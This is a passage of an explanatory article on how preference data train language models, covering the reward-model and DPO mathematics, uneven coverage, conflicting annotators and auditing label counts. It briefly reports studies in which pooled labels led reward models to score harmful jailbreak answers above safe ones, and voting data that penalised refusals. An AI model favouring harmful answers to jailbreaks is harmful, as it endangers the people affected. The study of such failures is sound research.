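# Uneven coverage in preference datasets, and how a few labels come to decide model behaviour

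## How preference data trains a model

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. The judge is usually a person, but increasingly an AI system. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records late in training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a vast collection of it (pretraining) and has usually been trained to imitate a smaller set of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It can hold a conversation, but its developers also care about tone, caution and candour, which nobody knows how to write down as a formula. They collect comparisons instead because, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier for both people and AI judges to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

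How much a single label can matter depends on what training does with it, so the mechanics come first.

### One comparison and the reward model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven preference datasets, includes the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response answers yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other answers that it depends on individual beliefs. Suppose the annotator, the person who gives the label, picks the first response. The resulting record, called a comparison, consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$, the rejected response $y_r$, and the label that marks which response was chosen.

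The record doesn't show why the annotator preferred one response. The annotator may have liked its directness, or may simply think hot dogs are sandwiches. Some interfaces let annotators rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out that the "chosen" label marks only the better of the two responses, and that both can be wrong.

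In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using comparisons, developers first train a reward model. This is typically a copy of a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a prompt and a response into one number, the score. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise: the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Fitting the scores to the labels means making this loss as small as possible:

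$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\phi$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its comparisons, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The minus sign makes the loss large when the reward model gave a low probability to the annotator's choice.

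Suppose the reward model starts out scoring the flat yes, which the annotator chose, at 0.2 and the hedge at 0.8. The difference is −0.6, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Training pushes the flat yes's score up relative to the hedge's. When the difference reaches +1.5, the predicted chance is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The strength of the push is one minus the predicted chance, so it has fallen from 0.65 to 0.18, and a label that the reward model already predicts with confidence hardly changes it.

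Only the difference between the two responses' scores counts, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any function of the prompt to all the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A feature that both responses share also tends to cancel, so the comparison gives little or no information about whether people like that feature.

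### From scores to behaviour

The reward model now stands in for the annotators. Developers sample fresh responses from the language model, score them, and adjust the language model to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this difference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, without the penalty the language model can move towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse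 onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Two things multiply together here, the reference model's habits and the reward. Suppose the reference model gave the hedge three times as often as the flat yes. With a score difference of 1.5 in favour of yes and $\beta = 1$, the odds move from 1:3 to about 1.5:1. And if the reward model scores two responses alike, their odds stay exactly where the reference model had them.

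Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the last equation for the reward. Write $s_\theta(x,y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the shift in a response's log-probability since this stage of training began. For a language model that solves the problem exactly, the reward is $\beta$ times the shift, plus a term that contains $Z(x)$. That awkward term is the same for both responses, so it vanishes from the difference. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss yields

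$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{s_\theta(x,y_c)-s_\theta(x,y_r)\}\big)\Big]$$

A shift is positive when the language model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The first shift is for the chosen response and the second is for the rejected one, and $\beta$ scales the difference between them. The other symbols have the same meanings as before.

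In the hot dog example, the language model and the reference model are identical at the start, so both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of the flat yes and lowers that of the hedge, and these changes are larger when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability of the flat yes has risen by 2 while that of the hedge has fallen by 3, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

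The loss would also be 0.47 if yes had *fallen* by 1 and the hedge by 6. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both responses tend to fall in practice, and the rejected response's probability falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no comparison, though the practical effect remains unclear.

### Three draws, three kinds of coverage

Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three draws. In the notation used here, with $\ell$ for the label and $y_A, y_B$ for the two responses before anyone has judged them, the probability of a record is

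$$\Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y_A,y_B\mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(\ell\mid x,y_A,y_B)$$

Someone, often the annotator, writes a prompt, and one or more language models produce candidate responses. A person or an AI judge then labels which response is better. Coverage, meaning how well the comparisons span what the model will encounter in use, can be uneven at each step.

Prompt coverage is the obvious kind. A dataset may hold thousands of requests for travel plans and a dozen questions about inheritance law.

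Response coverage is easier to miss. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, even a large number of labels cannot show which values people prefer. A dataset could therefore have many prompts about religion and still contain nothing on this question. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the features on which a dataset's paired responses differ.

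Annotator coverage concerns whose judgement the labels record. Controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbot answers, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points. The two datasets also contain different prompts, so differences between the voters may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a developer who pools the datasets is probably training on labels that conflict about when to refuse.

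### Where the labels come from in 2026

Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the comparisons used to train the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor and agrees on written instructions with them, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Developers have to book work on high-demand subjects such as mathematics and code weeks ahead, so scheduling and budget presumably affect which subjects the data covers before labelling begins.

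Products also supply labels. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they preferred. Many other applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which rate a single response instead of comparing two. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on such feedback or only uses it to evaluate its models. Public voting sites are another source, and votes from one of them, LMArena, are among the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed.

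Most of the popular open datasets for DPO and related methods now use labels from a strong model that rated the outputs of other models. UltraFeedback was the first prominent one. AI labels are popular largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise but little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. That bias matters for an audit because a million labels from one judge all share the same biases. Some recipes don't judge individual pairs at all. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, responses from a large model were labelled as chosen, and responses from a much smaller model of the same family as rejected.

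Most of what the large laboratories do is not public. Lambert writes in the edition of 29 November 2026 that no open model has fully open human preference data released together with the methods used to collect it. Both parts of that condition matter, because some human preference data are public. The largest recent sets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert adds that the mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

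Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) objected in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that outsiders were testing finished chatbots heavily while developers rarely released the reward models behind them. Researchers can now download many reward models, but the training data have not become similarly available. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the sources of newly written human data and the instructions given to data workers. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. The indicators changed between editions, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed earlier.

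In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and describes its standards for pay and wellbeing. The passage on these workers omits their number and the languages and topics they cover. Anthropic's June 2026 card for the preceding models has almost the same paragraph. Outside auditors must therefore rely on public datasets, which may not resemble the private ones.

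### Two claims

Two claims about such data need testing: that coverage is uneven, and that a few labels decide what the model does where coverage is thin.

Counting can establish that a preference dataset has only a few labels for some kinds of prompt. The claim that those few labels decide the model's behaviour on such prompts is causal. It means that removing or reversing them, with everything else unchanged, would change the behaviour. A small sample makes this plausible, since there are few other labels to average out one annotator's odd choice, but doesn't prove it, because something else may determine the behaviour where labels are few.

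Where preference data has gaps, a reward model's scores probably depend on the model that training started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. The researchers then used them to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about love and family. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that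 many.

The evidence is limited because the answers were single words and the models in these training runs were small, with two or three billion parameters. The claim that general-purpose comparisons seldom set love against freedom is also a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, few labels cover this choice, and the starting model influenced the result more than they did. The language model's own tendencies then enter through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has the stronger influence wherever the reward model scores responses almost equally.

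A model's behaviour on a topic with few labels may also come from labels on other topics. All comparisons adjust the same parameters, so what the model learns from a heavily labelled topic can carry over to a sparsely labelled one. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in nearly every dataset favoured direct answers and structured formatting. If a model answers a question about inheritance law with confident bullet points, it may have learned that style from thousands of labels on other topics. Deleting the dozen labels on inheritance law would then leave the style unchanged.

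The dozen labels may instead agree with what the model would have done anyway. They then barely change the parameters, by the same arithmetic as in the hot dog example. The number of labels per topic is the same in all of these cases.

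## Why a few labels can decide behaviour where data are thin

Suppose a preference dataset contains twelve comparisons about condolence messages. In each one, a user wants help writing to a grieving colleague, and the main difference between the two candidate replies is that one is religious and the other secular. One annotator labelled eight of the comparisons and chose the religious reply every time. Four other annotators labelled one comparison each, and two of them chose the religious reply. The religious reply therefore won ten of the twelve comparisons.

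### The score gap and its error

Assume for now that nothing the model learns from other topics affects this one. A single number then describes the topic: the gap $g$ between the score of the religious reply and that of the secular one. Under the Bradley-Terry model the religious reply wins with probability $\sigma(g)$, and the loss is smallest when this probability equals the observed share of wins. With $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the estimate and its standard error are

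$$\hat g=\ln\frac{w}{l}=\ln\frac{10}{2}=1.61,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1w+\frac1l}=\sqrt{\frac1{10}+\frac12}=0.77$$

The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true gap if new annotators repeated the exercise. Most of it comes from the two losses, because the rarer outcome carries the least information. A 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.09 to 3.13, which means the true preference for religious condolences could be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

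Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the twelve labels as independent. Eight of them came from one person, who would probably have labelled a ninth pair the same way. Without that person's labels, the score is two to two and the gap is exactly 0. Because the interval just excludes zero, an analyst who ignored who gave the labels would report a statistically significant preference that reflected only one person's taste.

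Now take a topic with 10,000 comparisons, split 6,000 to 4,000. The gap is 0.405 and its standard error is 0.020. Removing eight winning labels moves the gap by about 0.001, a fifteenth of the standard error. In a large sample, removing $k$ wins changes the gap by roughly $k/w$, here 8/6,000. (Influence functions, which a later section covers, apply the same kind of approximation to whole models.)

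If the four other annotators had also chosen the religious reply, the count would be twelve to zero, and $\ln(12/0)$ is infinite. The loss would keep falling as the gap between the two replies' scores grew, and would never reach a minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) includes a small penalty on large scores in its analysis for this reason. In practice, the gap also stops growing when developers stop training, so the penalty or the length of training sets its size, rather than the labels.

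Unanimity is common in thin data. Four people drawn from an evenly divided population agree one time in eight by chance, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that each pair usually appears only once in open datasets, with one label. They calculate that estimating a single pair's win rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 81 to 97 labels when the true rate is between 30% and 70%. Nobody pays for that many labels per pair, so a reward model gets usable estimates only by pooling similar pairs, and those estimates depend on how many similar comparisons the dataset holds.

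### How optimization enlarges the gap

A gap in scores is not yet a behaviour. The exact solution given in the previous section multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the gap and on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{religious})}{\pi^*(\text{secular})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{religious})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{secular})}\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat g}{\beta}\Big)$$

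Since $\hat g=\ln(w/l)$, the factor is the ratio of wins to losses raised to the power $1/\beta$. For the condolences, it is 5 when $\beta=1$ and 25 when $\beta=0.5$.

| Labels | Gap | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolences, all 12 | 1.61 | 5 | 25 | 9.8 million |
| Condolences without the one annotator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large topic, 6,000 to 4,000 | 0.405 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |

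Suppose the reference model writes one religious condolence for every hundred secular ones. At $\beta=0.5$ the odds of a religious condolence become 25 to 100, or 1 to 4, so a fifth of condolence messages are religious. Without the one annotator, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 100.

The error grows with the gap. At $\beta=0.5$, the 95% interval for the condolence factor runs from 1.2 to about 520, compared with 2.1 to 2.4 for the large topic.

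The optimizer also exaggerates preferences where data are plentiful. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in the hot dog example, a 60% majority among 10,000 labels becomes odds of 58 to 1 in a model that started at even odds. But most of a large group really had that preference, whereas in the condolences example the optimizer exaggerates the preference of one person.

These figures describe the exact optimum, but real training usually stops short of it. They also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, which limits how large a gap can get. If the reference model writes a reply one time in a million, a factor of 25 raises that only to 25 in a million.

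### When topics share parameters

As the previous section explained, a real reward model's scores for condolences also depend on labels from other topics and on the starting model, because no separate parameter controls those scores.

A rough way to picture this is to treat everything else in training as a forecast. Let $m$ be the gap the model would have had with no condolence labels at all, and let $\tau$ measure how easily the topic's gap can depart from that forecast. The standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates gives

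$$g\approx\frac{m/\tau^2+\hat g/\text{SE}^2}{1/\tau^2+1/\text{SE}^2}$$

Each estimate's weight is proportional to one over its squared error. Suppose the model learned from labels on other topics to prefer plain secular prose, so that $m=-1$.

| Link to other topics | Gap with all 12 labels | Gap without the one annotator | Effect of that annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Loose (τ = 2) | 1.27 | −0.20 | 1.47 |
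| Tight (τ = 0.25) | −0.75 | −0.94 | 0.19 |

The same eight labels move the score by 1.47 or by 0.19. With the tight link, the model scores the secular reply higher even though the religious one won ten of twelve comparisons. On the large topic, the tight link and the same contrary forecast only reduce the gap from 0.405 to 0.396. So when a topic has few labels, its scores are sensitive both to those labels and to everything outside the topic.

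Neural networks have no parameter called $\tau$, but several factors should make its equivalent larger or smaller. Religious vocabulary is distinctive, so training can change how the model scores it without changing much else, which favours the twelve labels. Repeated passes over the data also favour them, as does disagreement with the forecast, because a label changes the model more when the model had given it a low probability. A subtler contrast, such as a slightly warmer tone, recurs in thousands of comparisons on other topics, so the dense topics should determine how the model scores it. They may also determine the religious contrast if the religious replies happen to be longer and annotators elsewhere preferred longer replies.

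The starting model has the most influence when almost none of the comparisons contain a given contrast and training is short. The persistent difference that Christian and colleagues found between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma seems to be an example.

Generalizing from densely labelled areas can help. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them, leaving out the best response. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model still raised the best response's probability, because the comparisons contained information about which features people valued. At the same time, the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about any third. With 500 responses and comparisons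 among half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the responses left out of the comparisons, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

Sharing weights across comparisons can also override a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case constructed by Ge and colleagues (2024), in which scores are weighted sums of features. Every voter prefers one option to another, but the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks the two the other way round. This happens because all the comparisons have to share one set of weights, and the weights that best fit the rest get this pair wrong. On a topic with few labels, the model can therefore rank two options the wrong way round even when every labeller agrees on which is better.

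### What theorists mean by coverage

Theorists who study preference learning have tried to state exactly when a dataset is good enough. They also call their conditions "coverage", though these are narrower than the everyday idea.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$, and collect the differences in a matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, which records how much the comparisons varied along each feature. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, their condition is that

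$$\Big\|\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,y^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|_2$$

is not too large. Here $y^*(x)$ is the best response to prompt $x$, and $v$ is a baseline that the analyst may choose, for instance the most common feature vector in the data. The quantity is small when the comparisons varied a lot along the features that set the best responses apart from the baseline.

With a single feature, the quantity equals $1/\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the share of comparisons that set a response with the feature against one without it. Suppose the twelve condolence pairs sit in a dataset of $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons and no others contrast religious with secular replies. The quantity is then 91. The error bound multiplies it by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the product is proportional to $1/\sqrt{qn}$, which is $1/\sqrt{12}$. The other 99,988 comparisons don't affect this result. It depends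 only on the number of condolence pairs, which also drove the standard error earlier.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that one label can make a model choose a bad reply, even in a very large dataset. Their proof uses abstract features, which condolence messages can illustrate. Suppose a reply can be religious or secular, and warm or plain. The true weights are −1 for religious and +0.1 for warm, so the best reply is warm and secular. In all but one of the $n$ comparisons, annotators choose between a warm religious reply and a plain religious one, which teaches the model about warmth. In the remaining comparison, an annotator chooses between a plain religious reply and a plain secular one, and picks the religious one with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. When that happens, the fitted weight on religion is positive. A system that gives the highest-scoring reply then writes a religious message,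 which is at least one point worse than the best reply under the true weights. More comparisons about warmth don't correct this, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is.

The coverage condition holds in this example, because a warm secular reply differs from a plain secular one only in warmth, which the data cover thoroughly. But the religious replies cause a problem, because their high score depends on one label. Zhu and colleagues show that subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score, a method they call pessimism, solves this problem, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

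They suggest that the penalty for diverging from the reference model does a similar job in practice. Song and colleagues are doubtful, because the probability of particular responses can rise enormously even when the overall divergence is small. The condolence figures partly support them. Raising the share of religious messages from 1% to 20% on a condolence prompt produces a divergence of only 0.43. If one prompt in ten thousand is about condolences, that adds 0.00004 to the average divergence, which a developer watching the average would never notice.

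Song and colleagues define coverage by probabilities instead of features. They assume that the responses in the data came from the reference model. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every language model }\pi$$

So the reference model must give every possible response a reasonable chance. If the only two possible condolences were a religious one and a secular one, at odds of 1 to 100, $C$ would be 101. Over all the texts a language model could write, $C$ is astronomically large. Local coverage requires the bound only for models within a limited divergence of the reference model, so the constant can be much smaller.

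They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF, while DPO needs global coverage. If reward scores never exceed $R'$ in size, the RLHF solution cannot diverge from the reference model by more than $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because it measures divergence only on responses in the data. In their counterexample, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. A model trained with DPO can fit those two almost perfectly and still assign probability to the third, because the DPO loss does not penalize this.

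Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, reasonably object that this shows only that such a model fits the data well, and that it is unclear whether DPO would ever arrive at it. DPO did raise the probability of unseen responses in the simulation without shared features, so the worry has some basis, but large language models have many shared features.

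Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put a price on poor coverage. They measure coverage by how much the features of the sampled responses vary compared with those of the ideal model's responses. In the worst case, they prove, once the error is already small, no method limited to a fixed set of responses from the initial model can reduce it faster than in proportion to $C/n$. With $C=100$, then, ten thousand labels are worth about a hundred. (Collecting new responses from the model as it improves gets round the limit.)

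None of these conditions depends on who the annotators are, so twelve labels from one person give the same $\Sigma$ and $C$ as twelve labels from twelve people.

### DPO and the number of times each pair appears

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO may get the ranking wrong even with global coverage and unlimited honest labels.

A language model cannot represent every possible set of scores. It has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. DPO fits the closest scores the model can represent, measuring closeness by an average over pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by the number of times annotators compared it. These weights don't matter if the model can represent the true scores, but otherwise they determine which errors remain.

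Their counterexample needs only three responses: a formulaic condolence, a personal one and a curt one, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the model's probabilities for them, in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The model starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the formulaic condolence more likely and the personal one less likely, and lowering it does the reverse.

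Suppose nearly all comparisons set formulaic notes against curt ones. Annotators prefer the formulaic note 73% of the time, just as the true scores imply, and DPO raises $\theta$ to match. With $\beta=1$ it settles near $\theta=1$. The formulaic note now has a probability of 67%, the curt one 24%, and the personal one, which people like best, 9%. If nearly all comparisons set formulaic notes against personal ones instead, DPO settles near $\theta=-0.5$. The probabilities become 51% for the personal note, 31% for the curt one and 19% for the formulaic one. That is the exact opposite ranking, from the same people with the same opinions. (It isn't fully right either, since the curt note should come last.)

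Even a moderate imbalance can make DPO move in the wrong direction. Starting from $\theta=0$, this happens once annotators have compared formulaic with curt notes more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other two pairs, a threshold found by setting the slope of the loss at that point to zero. Real datasets probably contain imbalances of that size, because nobody plans how often each kind of contrast comes up.

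The reference model in this example gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with $C=3$. Global coverage is therefore not sufficient on its own. Song and colleagues proved that it suffices when DPO's implied scores are accurate on the reference model's own responses, but in this example those scores are inaccurate.

It is hard to say how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters, because a one-parameter model is about as inflexible as a model can be. Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a corrected method, AuxDPO, and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback dataset. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well a model tells better responses from worse ones, accuracy rose by 32% over the starting model, compared with 14% for ordinary DPO. This is evidence that a method can get better results than DPO from the same data. But the experiment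 didn't vary how often each pair appears, so the reversal itself remains a theoretical result.

### Annotators who want different things

So far we have assumed that there is one true preference, which the labels reveal more or less well. But the people who labelled the condolences may want different messages from one another. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not available to the reward model. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. Other examples are the instructions the annotator was following and human inconsistency.

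Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. The paper proves that when context such as family income is hidden, no method can in general recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

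The reward model instead learns a kind of election result. If every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and labels are unlimited, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each one beats the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also proves this result, without the penalty on large scores.

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a religious condolence first, a secular one second and a curt one last. The other 40% rank the secular one first, the curt one second and the religious one last. The religious message beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The secular message wins 40% of the time against the religious one and every time against the curt one, so it averages 70%. The reward model ranks the secular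 message first, even though most annotators prefer the religious one.

The fitted ranking here depends on the equal mix of pairs. If annotators compare religious with secular messages more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the religious message comes first, even though no one's preferences have changed. Unlike the DPO reversal, this one can happen even with a flexible model, since each reply in the calculation has its own score.

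Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't show whose preferences they reflect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the different types of annotator behind them, and that this requires rankings of three or more. In the condolence topic, a ten-to-two count could come from a population in which five people in six prefer religious messages, or from one enthusiast who supplied two thirds of the labels and four people who disagree with one another. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that under Borda count people can gain by misreporting their preferences, and someone who supplies two thirds of a topic's labels would have an unusually good opportunity to do so.

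The evidence from real data concerns the instructions given to annotators. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the pairs never learns which criterion applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

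| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the two groups' labels produced a model that prefers the harmful answer a quarter of the time, though neither group of annotators was asked to aim for that. A different ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness labels would presumably have produced a different rate.

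They also trained models that output a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. A drop like that can alert a developer to unrecorded hidden context. However, this test used a large dataset and two sharply different instructions, and twelve labels would be far too few to show the drop.

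## Counting topics, languages and behaviours in the data

The condolence example began with a topic known to have twelve comparisons. In a real dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons, nobody knows beforehand which topics have so few, so an audit starts by counting the comparisons on each topic.

### Building the table

The auditor first chooses categories. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve kinds of task, such as maths, editing and role play. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) uses six topics: regional knowledge, general knowledge, chat, reasoning, safety and translation. Broad categories are good for comparing datasets, but they can hide gaps. A hundred thousand "information seeking" prompts may include almost nothing about inheritance law, so an auditor concerned about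 that subject needs a category for it.

A language model then sorts the prompts. Guo and colleagues instructed theirs to give each prompt the single most specific label that fitted and to ignore the prompt's language. Native speakers checked 200 randomly chosen examples and agreed with 98% of the labels.

Checking 200 examples can show whether a classifier works on common categories but not on rare ones, since a category with 1% of the data contributes only about two examples. Errors also distort the counts of rare categories the most. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are about inheritance law, and the classifier finds all of them but wrongly adds 1% of the others. It is 99% accurate overall, but it counts 1,099 prompts about inheritance law, about eleven times the true number.

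If the classifier catches a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly adds a share $f$ of the rest, the auditor can recover the true share $p$ from the observed share $q$:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $q=0.01099$, $s=1$ and $f=0.01$, this gives the correct count of 100 prompts. If the auditor had estimated $f$ as 0.0105, the result would be 50. For a rare category, it is safer to have people read all 1,099 flagged prompts, plus a sample of the rest to look for missed cases.

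Behaviours need a second pass, this time over the responses: does each one refuse, add a warning, or agree with the user's opinion? The auditor can then count comparisons for each combination of topic, language and behaviour. The combinations matter because totals can conceal an empty cell, as in this invented dataset:

| | English | Korean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
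| Everything else | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Korean has 2,000 comparisons and safety has 1,000, so both look well covered, but none of the safety comparisons are in Korean. If topic and language were unrelated, 200 of them would be. The totals would be the same with any number of Korean safety comparisons from 0 to 1,000.

Crossing categories quickly reduces the number of comparisons in each cell. Twelve tasks, fourteen languages and five behaviours make 840 cells, so a dataset of 5,000 comparisons has an average of about six per cell. Some cells will be empty whatever the developer does, so it helps to decide in advance which ones matter. An auditor who classifies only a sample also can't assume that a category missing from the sample is missing from the dataset. If a category doesn't appear in 1,000 random comparisons, its true share could still be as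 high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence (three divided by the sample size), or 810 comparisons in a dataset of 270,000.

The last step is to run the same classifier over prompts from real use and divide each cell's share of the data by its share of use. A ratio well below one means the data underrepresent something people ask for. Companies can use their own logs for this. Outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, though the people who agreed to share their chats may not be typical users. Djuhera and colleagues compared datasets with one another but not with real use.

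The count matters as well as the ratio because, as the previous section showed, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of relevant comparisons. A cell with a ratio of 0.2 and 10,000 comparisons may be fine, while one with a ratio of 1 but only twelve comparisons is fragile. Rare but dangerous requests probably deserve more labels than their share of use suggests.

### Five open datasets side by side

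Djuhera and colleagues applied this kind of counting to five open datasets that developers use for DPO. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled each prompt's task, difficulty, quality and language. A separate reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses. One of the five datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, consists entirely of code. The other four cover a range of tasks:

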